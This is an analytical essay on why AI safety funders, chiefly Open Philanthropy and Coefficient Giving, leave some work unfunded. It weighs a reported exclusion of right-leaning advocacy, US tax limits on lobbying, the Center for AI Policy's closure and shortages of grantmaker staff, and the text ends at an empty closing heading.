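The complaints about funding for right-leaning groups and for political advocacy are easy to confuse. A conservative think tank that publishes research on AI is an ordinary charity under American law, so a donor who rejects it because of its politics does so by choice. A group that lobbies Congress may struggle to raise money even if it is on good terms with both parties, because the law limits which donors can pay for lobbying.

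### The argument over right-leaning groups

Habryka wrote in 2024 that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He thought the reason was Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party. He also predicted that policy groups dependent on Open Philanthropy would avoid conservatives for fear of losing all their money, which would make AI policy more partisan.

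Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, gave his own account that November in a forum post, *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wrote that almost all the American policy work his organisation funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He added that most people in the field and their contacts leaned left, regardless of who funded the work. He therefore considered work that reached conservatives especially urgent and neglected, and his team regularly recommended such projects to several funders.

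A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of those funders. The reader thought a funder this important to a field should say openly what it would not support, though they did not blame a donor for declining work that conflicted with its values. Someone who cared about right-leaning policy might then decide to earn money and donate it instead of starting a group that the largest funder would refuse.

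Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that this exclusion had fuzzy boundaries, which might shift, and was far narrower than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures did fund many people who worked with Republicans, including fellows of Horizon, a programme that places technology experts in government. Muehlhauser expected these people to work with Republicans more now that the party was about to control the White House and both houses of Congress.

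Talking to Republicans was therefore acceptable, but some advocacy by right-leaning groups was not. Another critic of Open Philanthropy thought this distinction mattered in practice. They suggested asking what percentage of a "bipartisan" group's staff was Republican, since an almost entirely Democratic team may have few Republican contacts and a shallow grasp of Republican ideas.

### Too few proposals or too little money

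Muehlhauser did not think the exclusion should change many people's plans. He said that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-leaning work on catastrophic AI risk, but that his team had searched for years and found only a few projects that cleared its bar.

Habryka thought the refusal to fund right-leaning groups was part of the reason there were so few. Good Ventures supplied most of the money, and the other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so anyone thinking of starting such a group had good reason to do something else.

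Muehlhauser wrote that other funders declined most of his team's recommendations, but that the recommendations still often led to a group getting funded. Both can be true when several donors consider each proposal. If five donors each accept 30% of proposals and decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will accept a given proposal. If all five share the same worries, they tend to accept or reject the same proposals, and the chance falls towards 30%.

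Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much money the other donors had. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, particularly for his own team, and pointed to a large pooled fund. Habryka estimated that other donors put about $20 million a year into that fund and credited Open Philanthropy with half of it, or $10 million. Good Ventures gave roughly $600 million a year, so it would take about three such funds for the other donors' share to reach 5%.

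Open Philanthropy later put other donors' share for 2024 at about 15%. That figure does not settle the matter, because Habryka counted only money that would have gone elsewhere without Open Philanthropy's advice. He also accepted that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI policy, the area in dispute, but neither of them gave a figure for that area.

Habryka also objected that Muehlhauser's team did not meet most of the people who could do good work on the right, which he blamed on earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two right-leaning projects that had found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them overall. Muehlhauser asked him to send such people to the team's open call, and guessed that in the unhelpful cases his team had judged the project weak. He thought this reflected well on the team because it showed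 that being right-leaning was not enough to get its support.

An example shows why Muehlhauser's experience fits both accounts. Suppose ten people could each start a good right-leaning policy group, but will leave their jobs only if they have at least an even chance of funding. All ten apply if Good Ventures is a possible donor, because their chance is then 60%, but none apply if it isn't, because their chance drops to 40%. The remaining donors then have millions of dollars unspent, and a programme officer can truthfully report that good proposals are scarce.

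Muehlhauser's earlier essay, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, offers some support for his side. He wrote that his team had struggled to find enough high-value grants since it began around 2015, partly because very few people shared its concern for the long-term future. That shortage affected AI governance as a whole, so excluding right-leaning groups cannot have caused it.

The field then grew, and training new people was one of the main things Open Philanthropy funded. By 2024 the field had many more policy specialists, but most of them were on the left. This may simply be because most people who worry about AI risk are on the left. It may also be because of where Open Philanthropy recruited and what newcomers expected it to support. If so, Habryka is right that funders were partly responsible for the lack of conservative applicants.

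### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Comparing proposals from before and after the partial reopening would test whether the refusal had deterred right-leaning groups from applying. Suppose that in the year before the reopening, Open Philanthropy received 100 serious proposals from nonpartisan policy groups and 10 from right-leaning ones. If both numbers have doubled two years later, the whole field has grown and the refusal probably had little effect. If nonpartisan proposals have doubled but right-leaning ones have risen to 60, the refusal had probably been deterring them.

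Republicans took control of Washington in January 2025, which also made right-leaning work more attractive. A rise in this work starting that month would suggest that the election was the cause, while a rise starting after October would suggest that Good Ventures was. But new groups take months to form, so the two effects would overlap.

The quality of the proposals matters as much as their number. If many more arrive and nearly all are weak, Muehlhauser was right that the shortage was of good opportunities. Assessors could score old and new proposals together without knowing which donors were willing to fund them. It would also help to ask people who considered starting a right-leaning group why they didn't.

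Good Ventures agreed to consider right-leaning projects only case by case, so a founder still cannot count on its funding. The test would therefore probably understate the effect of the original refusal. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which may bring it into contact with more people. The announcement's examples of recent grants include no right-leaning policy group, but they are few and nearly all technical, so this is hardly evidence either way.

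### What American law allows

American non-profits are classified by the section of the tax code that exempts them. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It is a private foundation if its money comes from a few sources, such as one family, and a public charity if it has broader support. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. It has much more political freedom, but its donors generally get no charitable deduction.

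The rules are strictest for private foundations. A foundation must generally pay a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and another 100% if it does not correct the spending in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Spending $1 million on lobbying could therefore cost a foundation $2.2 million, including the taxes. Managers who knowingly approve the spending may also owe tax.

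According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, the same tax applies to spending meant to influence a specific election. It also applies to grants to organisations that are not public charities, unless the foundation takes "expenditure responsibility", which means monitoring how the grantee uses the money. A foundation that does this can therefore fund a 501(c)(4)'s research, but not its lobbying.

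Foundations can support lobbying indirectly. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that a foundation may fund a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as the foundation does not earmark the grant for lobbying. The grant does not become taxable if the charity later spends the money on lobbying.

By default, "no substantial part" of a public charity's activities may be lobbying. This test has no fixed percentage, although courts have accepted levels between 5% and 20% of spending. A charity can choose numerical limits instead, but fewer than 2% of those eligible do. The table shows these limits for charities of different sizes, based on the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. It also shows the lower limit for "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators.

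| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying allowed | Share of spending | Of which grassroots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.6 million | $230,000 | 14% | $57,500 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 6% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it regularly spends more than one and a half times the limit. Because of the $1 million ceiling, even a large donor cannot build a major lobbying operation inside one charity.

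Much policy work does not count as lobbying. Charities can publish nonpartisan analysis, testify when a legislature officially invites them and talk to government agencies about matters other than legislation. But an appeal to the public can count as lobbying even if it names no bill. The law therefore makes it easier to fund a report on AI regulation than a campaign to get Congress to act on it.

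The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* states that charities may not take part in election campaigns at all, which rules out endorsing or opposing candidates and giving to their campaigns. Charities can still register voters and publish voter guides if they do not favour any candidate.

By contrast, 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit and take part in campaigns if this is not their primary activity (Chung 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). The public generally does not learn who their large donors are.

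Political action committees, or PACs, exist to influence elections. One type, the super PAC, can raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but cannot give money to candidates or parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, which confirmed in *AO 2010-11* (2010) that individuals, companies, unions and other political committees can all contribute.

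The Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limits in 1983, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to subsidise lobbying through the tax system. It noted that a group could use a 501(c)(4) for lobbying and a separate 501(c)(3) for its other work. Several AI policy groups do this, which leaves them with two budgets, and foundations can usually fund only the 501(c)(3).

### How the law alone can leave work unfunded

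Suppose a donor has put $980 million into a private foundation and kept $20 million outside it. The foundation funds only grants that do at least 10 units of good per dollar. Six lobbying groups each need $5 million and would do 20 units per dollar. Funding four of them uses up the money outside the foundation. The other two get nothing, although they would do twice as much good per dollar as the foundation's weakest grant and the donor has no objection to them.

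The donor could give more personal money but would lose the tax deduction. If a deduction saves 35 cents per dollar, a donor who gives up $1 million after tax can provide either $1 million to a lobbying group or about $1.54 million to a charity. A lobbying group must then do 15.4 units of good per dollar to match a charity that does 10. A group that does 12 or 14 would not get the money even if nobody cared about reputation, but one that does 20 still should. The tax disadvantage is smaller for donors who have already used up their yearly deductions.

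The law therefore works partly as a cap on lobbying money and partly as a stricter standard for it. Both affect 501(c)(4) groups whether they lean left or right, but not a conservative think tank that does only charitable work.

Other funders face the same obstacles. Tristan Williams, a former researcher at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that legal and institutional restrictions put about 38% of American giving out of reach of 501(c)(4)s. Williams found that Founders Pledge excluded such groups from its AI recommendations and that the Long-Term Future Fund did not seem to have supported any. A charity that gives too much to lobbying groups also risks its own charitable status.

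### The action fund and the couple's own money

Open Philanthropy had a separate legal entity for some of this work, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups' funding, calls it the organisation's political arm and says it became independent in 2017 under Tuna's leadership.

InfluenceWatch also credits the action fund with 322 grants for criminal justice reform since 2015, worth $128 million. That figure is probably too high for the fund alone, because it comes from Open Philanthropy's database, which combines grants from several sources, and it starts two years before the fund became independent. It still suggests that Open Philanthropy was willing to work in a politically contested field.

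Open Philanthropy also directed money to AI lobbying. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group, received large grants through Open Philanthropy for both its 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) work. Williams found no other 501(c)(4) among Open Philanthropy's published AI grants, though funders do not publish every grant of this kind. The ARI grants show that neither the law nor a blanket policy had stopped Moskovitz and Tuna's advisers from supporting lobbying.

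The couple also donate to political groups personally. In 2016 they promised $20 million to Democratic PACs and allied groups, which made them the third-largest donors of that election, according to InfluenceWatch. In 2018 Moskovitz gave $3 million to MoveOn.org Political Action and $2 million to the Senate Majority PAC. Donors on this scale can fund AI lobbying with their own money, so the law would better explain a delay or a smaller grant from them than a lasting refusal.

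Their giving also makes fear of controversy a poor explanation for the limits on right-leaning work. Moskovitz has said he puts up with anxiety about retaliation for supporting political causes he believes in. A committed Democrat might decline to fund conservative advocacy simply because he disagrees with much of it, even if nobody would find out.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) that urged Congress to pass strong safety laws, is the best-documented case of a group failing to raise money. Its model bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a new government office to block their release. CAIP was not right-leaning, but in 2025 it rewrote the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on officials so that it would appeal more to Republicans.

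The Center for AI Policy raised money easily at first. It started in 2023 with support from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a programme run by Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also backed it. In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, according to its executive director, Green-Lowe. He spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising the money for that person's annual salary.

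CAIP's income fell by more than half in 2025. By May, it had ten staff, a minimum budget of $1.6 million a year and about $150,000 in cash, enough for roughly five weeks. It had unsuccessfully asked eight funders and individuals for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. It closed soon afterwards.

Green-Lowe said none of the funders had offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some told him they had more promising options. Others no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, or had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. None of these reasons concerns the law or bad publicity, although funders may not always give their real reasons.

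The law did contribute, because two willing donors held back money over the type of organisation involved. One had promised money for a 501(c)(3) partner organisation, but CAIP could not use the gift because the tax authorities had not yet approved the partner. The other, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had announced that it would limit its funding for 501(c)(4)s.

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years, and three offices accepted its edits to their bills. It was also the only listed supporter of a bill to screen orders of synthetic DNA. None of the three edited bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He saw the meetings mainly as preparation for a crisis, when legislators would want a plan from people they already trusted.

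Williams admitted that nobody knew whether CAIP had made a difference. People who knew the funders told Williams that CAIP's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too fast, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members in a disagreement over direction. Williams came to give these problems more weight, but reported that nobody had called CAIP harmful.

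CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence about any exclusion by Good Ventures. Seven other funders and individuals also turned it down, and most of them did not depend on Moskovitz. But they were not entirely independent of one another, since some relied on third parties' opinions, and a few influential sceptics could have put off several donors.

Green-Lowe also objected that no funder had ever told CAIP what results it expected. He asked how many bills a lobbying group with $2 million should be able to improve, and how many press mentions or meetings it should get. Without written criteria, he could not tell whether CAIP had failed to meet a funder's standards for advocacy or the funder disliked advocacy in general.

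### Doubts about whether advocacy helps

A funder with no legal constraints and no fear of publicity might still decline to fund lobbying, because failed lobbying can do lasting harm, while failed research usually wastes only the grant. Lobbying might commit the country to a badly designed law, and Congress rarely repeals laws. It could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Williams replied that a bill can be written to expire after some years, and that AI is entering party politics whether or not safety advocates get involved.

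Some funders also worry that a weak group will take up attention that a better one could use. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer has only 20–30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is right, one poor meeting uses up most of that time. Williams argued that good events make legislators want to hear more, citing Congressman Bill Foster, who attended a CAIP demonstration of AI risks and later went to other events on the subject.

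The critic who doubted "bipartisan" groups had also seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk to policymakers. The critic assumed Open Philanthropy thought the people involved were too inexperienced. They considered these interventions a poor trade-off, but said the practice had become less common and might sometimes have prevented harm.

Muehlhauser was also cautious because he was unsure which risks were worst, when they would arrive and what would help. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI money had therefore gone to training people and basic research, and less to campaigns for particular measures. In a later post he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing AI risk and encouraged people with strong views to argue for them loudly. But he thought most concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips, had come from dozens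 of people working for years behind the scenes.

This explains a preference for research better than it explains a shortage of lobbyists, because lobbyists also work mostly behind the scenes. Green-Lowe counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and argued that the ratio should be reversed, because many good proposals had nobody to turn them into draft laws or promote them.

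### Telling the reasons apart

Legal limits, doubts about advocacy and aversion to controversy can all end in the same polite refusal, but they predict different behaviour.

| Reason for refusing | The funder should still support | What would change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | the same people's research, through a charity | money held outside the foundation |
| Doubts about advocacy | research and training on the same policies | evidence that lobbying works, or a stronger team |
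| Aversion to controversy | lobbying that attracts little attention | anonymity, or another donor taking the lead |

Open Philanthropy's support for ARI suggests that it has doubts about particular groups rather than objecting to all lobbying. ARI covers present harms as well as catastrophic risks and focuses on moderate bills, such as those giving more money to the government's standards agency. CAIP openly warned of catastrophe and wanted powers that most AI companies would resist. A funder might prefer ARI because its bills are more likely to pass, its team is stronger or it attracts less hostility, but one comparison isn't enough to tell which.

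The evidence for aversion to controversy is mostly indirect. A government-relations specialist who knew Green-Lowe pointed out that opponents had deliberately linked AI safety groups to their donors, including in *Politico*, which Washington's political class reads closely. The specialist did not know whether this had affected any funder's decision about CAIP. Williams thought work by CAIP and other groups had since improved the coverage.

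Some readers suspected a financial motive, since several large donors have stakes in AI companies that strict laws might hurt. The person who raised this in a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal was not confident that it explained CAIP's troubles, and noted that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported CAIP anyway. Muehlhauser wrote that leading AI companies need substantial regulation, and that groups funded on Open Philanthropy's advice regularly propose rules that nearly all of those companies oppose.

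### How much money reaches advocacy

Williams estimated in 2025 that less than 2% of publicly reported AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Because funders often leave political grants out of their public lists, Williams put the true share between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5% as a best guess. That would be about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024.

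The $800 million total is itself a guess. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implied $450–750 million a year for AI safety, and 2.5% of that is about $11–19 million.

The money was also spread unevenly. In 2025, ARI had grants through Open Philanthropy and needed money less urgently than other groups. The Future of Life Institute, which has its own lobbying arm, still relied on a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin. Encode, which works on state and federal bills, had support from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund but wanted more. Several other groups were seeking money, including PauseAI US, which wants a global treaty against building superintelligence, and the Secure AI Project, which promotes safety laws in state legislatures.

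Outside donors were thus paying for much of the advocacy that Good Ventures did not support, including some of the most ambitious. After CAIP closed, Williams felt the lack of a group that would both warn openly of catastrophe and draft detailed federal legislation to prevent it. Several people told Williams they would welcome a successor to CAIP. Others thought the harder problem would be finding experienced advocates whom funders trusted, because at least ten fellowships trained AI safety researchers but none trained people to go straight into advocacy.

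## Other causes that produce the same gaps

If experienced advocates are scarce, money for advocacy can go unspent even when a donor is willing to give it. Similar shortages affect the rest of AI safety. A funder may have too few staff to assess proposals, may receive few good ones, or may expect too little benefit from those it receives. Applicants rejected for one of these reasons can easily suspect a cap on AI spending or a rule against their kind of work.

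### Too few people to assess grants

According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's GCR grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of programme staff working on them only doubled. Each was therefore handling about three and a half times as much money when public interest in AI suddenly grew and brought new opportunities.

Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking depended on very few people. Ajeya Cotra managed it until 2024, then moved to tracking AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety but failed to hire one, so Favaloro took over in late 2024. Mendel (2025) recalls in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he was the only candidate left when he was offered a job on the team. A year later, the team still had only three people investigating grants.

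*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes what this meant for applicants. In two and a half years on the AI governance team, Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly cleared the funding bar get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also sometimes had to turn down work he liked because of a funder's preferences. This was not a huge problem for him, but he knew of others who had much more trouble with it.

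A shortage of grantmakers leaves AI money unspent, whereas a binding cap does not. Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year.

A staff shortage can also look like a decision to exclude a subarea. For years, nobody at Open Philanthropy was clearly responsible for AI information security, which includes protecting models from theft, although Berger says the organisation recognised its importance early. Mendel wrote that if his team was neglecting a subject, the team quite likely lacked the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague replied that without Mendel they would have made fewer and less valuable grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Someone who saw those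 grants increase after he arrived might have thought the funder had dropped an objection to theory.

The research organisation FAR.AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other researchers. It said in *Grantmaking* that it could consider only people nominated by established experts, because it had limited capacity to evaluate candidates. Researchers without such contacts could not be considered, even though FAR.AI did not object to their subject.

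Short-staffed funders also have a reason to prefer large, familiar projects. Suppose a funder's bar is 10 units of good per dollar. A $10 million renewal does 12 units per dollar and takes 80 hours to check, while a newcomer's $100,000 project does 20 units per dollar and takes 40 hours. The renewal does 20 million more units than the same money would do at the bar, or 250,000 per hour of staff time. The small project adds 1 million, or 25,000 per hour. A team that is short of hours will choose the renewal, even though the small project does more good per dollar.

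### What faster approvals and larger grants changed

For its 2025 call for proposals, the technical team changed how it approved grants, and other teams considered copying it. Staff then spent the spring of 2026 speeding up AI and biosecurity grants more generally. Coefficient Giving reported that by September, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Investigations were shorter, and staff had dropped some steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for an initial $10 million for an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

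Grants also became larger. Most of the GCR grants over $20 million that the organisation had ever made dated from 2026.

Grantmakers can give away more money by investigating faster or by making larger grants, but only faster investigation lets them fund more applicants. For example, ten grantmakers who each spent 1,500 hours a year on investigations could make 150 grants if each took 100 hours. At an average of $1 million, those grants would total $150 million. Cutting the time to 60 hours would allow 250 grants worth $250 million. If the average grant then rose to $3 million, the total would reach $750 million, but the number of applicants funded would stay at 250.

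Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 but still named staff time as its main constraint. The shortage now mostly affects work that takes many staff hours per dollar, such as helping to start an organisation. Muehlhauser's team closed its open call for AI governance proposals to free up time for such work. A small policy group could therefore lose its easiest way to apply in a year when AI spending was growing very fast.

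Hiring also helped. Mendel wrote that his team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that staff had been the limit. If money had been the limit, the new staff would have had no extra money to grant, and if good projects had been scarce, they would have had to fund weaker ones. But the team was judging its own grants, and technical research was becoming more productive at the same time, which could have hidden a decline in project quality.

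### Misjudged returns

A funder with money and staff can still give too little because it underestimates what grants will achieve. In March 2025, Berger admitted that technical safety spending had grown too slowly and that Open Philanthropy was "now playing catchup". He blamed disappointment with past grants as well as the difficulty of hiring senior people.

The disappointment may have been reasonable at first. Berger described the mistake as being slow to notice that progress in AI had changed what technical work could achieve. Researchers could increasingly look in real systems for long-predicted dangers, such as a model trying to preserve itself.

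The two reasons probably reinforced each other. An organisation without an experienced specialist is slower to notice that a field has become more productive, and leaders who expect little from a field have less reason to hire a specialist in it.

In the earlier model, AI work was three times as valuable as other work and should have received $750 million of the $1,000 million budget. A funder that wrongly believes it is only 1.5 times as valuable will give it $600 million. A funder that caps AI work at 60% of its budget will give the same amount, with the same loss. The two funders' accounts would look identical that year, but the first would raise AI spending as soon as it corrected its estimate, while the second would also have to change its cap.

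Other donors were less pessimistic about technical research. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants in the area, and Coefficient Giving later said it was glad of this because it had been slow to act itself. So some worthwhile projects existed before Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was ready to pay for them.

When a funder underrates one kind of research, the gap looks more like an exclusion. Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas in its 2025 call for technical safety research and acknowledged that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for three of them, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than humans. After three conversations with the funder, one critic concluded that it could fund ideas about the hardest parts of alignment,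 but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers had the technical understanding to judge them. If the critic is right, a new grantmaker with that understanding could lead to more funding for such ideas without a change of policy.

### Too few founders and projects

According to Berger and Oehlsen, there were few obvious things to fund when Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015. Ten years later, they still thought the field was severely short of people and institutions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of documents about hiring, found that training programmes supplied plenty of young technical researchers but that the field lacked senior people to mentor them.

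Muehlhauser (2025), in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, wrote that he and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. His examples included software to stop the theft of AI models, tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, and technology to verify compliance with international treaties. A funder may spend nothing on treaty verification because nobody competent has offered to do it.

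A large number of applications doesn't prove that good projects are plentiful. The UK government's AI Security Institute received over 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than 8%. Perhaps most of the others were weak, or perhaps the project's £27 million could not cover all the good ones.

Funders also influence how many projects exist. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. Its first group had five fellows. The programme became MATS, which now trains several groups a year of around 100 people each, according to Coefficient Giving.

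In a faster case that Mendel describes, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing power, and Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal eventually received $1 million and founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. If Mendel had assessed only the original request, the records would show a $10,000 opportunity.

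The technical team ran its 2025 call partly to find out how much demand there was, and it gave away far more that year than it had expected to spend on the call. The field had looked short of projects in 2024 partly because the funder had not yet asked for them.

A lack of funding can also lead to a lack of projects. The deterrent effect that Habryka described for right-leaning groups could apply to any subject that funders leave out of their calls. EA Funds, which pools money from many donors, argues in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that projects able to use large sums later need quick early money from donors who accept that many will fail. Several years later, a funder that skipped this stage may find few large projects to support.

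Coefficient Giving increasingly tries to create the missing projects itself. Its staff decide what a new organisation should do, look for a founder and persuade that person to take the money. In September 2026, it also launched *Project Tailwind*, an open call for founders. Muehlhauser says that recruiting founders takes much more staff time than assessing applications, but that staff can find more founders by searching longer. Limited staff time therefore partly explains the shortage of founders.

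One commenter on Muehlhauser's 2026 post argued that if money is plentiful and strong applicants are rare, more grantmakers will help only if they are good at creating new projects, and that there was little public evidence that they were. MATS and Theorem are encouraging examples, but Coefficient Giving and its staff chose to publicise them, and nobody has published a list of failed attempts.

### Good organisations that stay short of money

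The blogger Scott Alexander found the claims about staff shortages puzzling. He named five organisations, including MATS and the research group METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He asked why Coefficient Giving, if it had the money, needed more staff before funding them. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation.

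Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser did not discuss them individually but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be waiting for an assessment, or it might have discovered a new need soon after its last grant, when the funder's staff had no time to investigate again. Its extra plans might be useful but fall below the funder's bar. Or it might want more of its money to come from other donors.

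A group that limits its reliance on any one donor can end up short of money even when Good Ventures is willing to give more. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. Suppose a group could use $6 million, refuses to take more than half its income from Good Ventures, and raises $2 million elsewhere. It can accept only $2 million from Good Ventures, which leaves it $2 million short. The group's own rule causes this gap, though it can look like a limit on Good Ventures' giving.

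Policy groups have an extra reason to be careful about their donors, because audiences judge them partly by who pays them. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a group working on European policy, which benefits from recognisably European funders. Such a group might do better with a smaller grant from a European donor than a larger one from Good Ventures.

### When a staff shortage begins as a budget decision

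Funders choose how many people to hire, so a staff shortage can be the delayed result of a decision about money. A hypothetical funder plans to spend $50 million a year on AI and employs five grantmakers. It later raises the plan to $150 million but needs 18 months to find and train ten more people. During that time, its staff can truthfully say that money is not the problem. But if the funder originally chose $50 million because it capped AI's share of its budget, the cap caused the shortage, even though the funder has since lifted it.

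Open Philanthropy's history only partly fits this example. Its slow spending plan in early 2023 gave it less reason to hire quickly. But a low budget can't explain why its team grew much more slowly than its grants between 2019 and 2022. Berger blamed a slow and careful hiring process, the small number of professionals in the field, and a failure to create enough opportunities for new leaders. By Hazell's rough count, programme staff grew by another 2 to 2.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

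Coefficient Giving also kept its staff small partly by choice. In its March 2026 letter, it said it moved more money and made more grants per employee than most philanthropies of its size, and that it wanted to keep its "relatively light staffing ratio". It still aimed to hire about 70 people that year.

It has had trouble filling jobs. Muehlhauser says hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned, and in May 2026 the AI teams extended a deadline because too few people had applied. A rejection email for the same jobs later mentioned over 1,500 applications, which a disappointed reader took as proof that there was no shortage. An older essay, *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, explains that an employer may lack people with particular skills even when many talented people apply.

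According to Hazell, the scarcest skill is managing others. Muehlhauser's team has hired several people straight from university, but each new junior grantmaker needs some of a manager's time. Readers suggested hiring more managers or accepting slightly weaker candidates. Mendel planned to lower his team's hiring standard a little but feared that lowering it a lot would do lasting harm. He admitted this might be the wrong trade-off. Coefficient Giving also competes for people who could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. In March 2026, it was still considering changes to make its pay more competitive.

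Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Suppose those grants do 12 units of good per dollar, and that without the new hire the money would wait a year and then do 10. The hire adds 60 million units, which a funder that requires 10 units per dollar should value at $6 million, so it should be willing to pay several times a normal salary to fill the job. If it isn't, it may doubt that the extra grants would be so good, or worry about downsides the calculation omits. Hazell mentions one such downside, which is that managers can check a researcher's work before it is released but find it harder to catch a grantmaker's bad decision in time.

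Much of this evidence also comes from people who were trying to recruit and had reason to make the job sound important. Muehlhauser and Mendel were advertising jobs on their own teams, and Hazell wanted more people to consider grantmaking. A funder may also find it easier to admit a staff shortage than to say that its main donor dislikes certain work. Berger's admissions deserve more weight because they reflect badly on his own organisation. Hazell's account of rejected proposals also deserves more weight because he had already left Coefficient Giving, although he was about to join another AI safety funder.

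### What hiring and rejection records would show

Coefficient Giving could settle much of this by publishing how many AI grantmaking jobs its leaders approved each year, what pay they offered and how many jobs they filled. If they approved ten jobs, raised the pay and still filled only four, suitable people were scarce. If they approved four jobs and filled them all while AI money went unspent, they chose to keep the team small. If the number of approved jobs rose and fell with AI's planned share of the budget, a cap may have limited AI spending by limiting hiring.

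Records of rejected proposals would help to separate the other causes.

| Cause | Hiring records | Rejection records |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause cap | approved jobs follow AI's share | good proposals on all subjects fail when AI money runs out |
| Subarea exclusion | nobody looks for a specialist in the subject | good proposals on one subject fail while AI money remains |
| Staff shortage | approved jobs stay empty | proposals wait for months or fail without a full assessment |
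| Misjudged returns | leaders approve few jobs because they expect little from the field | assessors give low scores, then rate similar proposals higher later |
| Shortage of projects | staff have time to spare | few proposals arrive, and new assessors also rate them poorly |

Staff shortages and exclusions would be the hardest causes to tell apart, because either can lead a programme officer to drop a proposal without fully assessing it. Coefficient Giving could distinguish them by checking what happened after it hired more people. If staff began assessing most of the neglected subjects but still avoided a few, lack of time would no longer explain the remaining gaps.

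The funder could also ask independent assessors to score a random sample of the proposals that never got a full assessment. If there were 1,000 such proposals and 15 out of a sample of 100 met its funding standard, the funder had probably missed about 150 good projects. Comparing the subjects of those 15 with the subjects of the grants it made would show whether the missed projects were spread across the field or concentrated in a few areas.

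## Which cause accounts for the gaps observed

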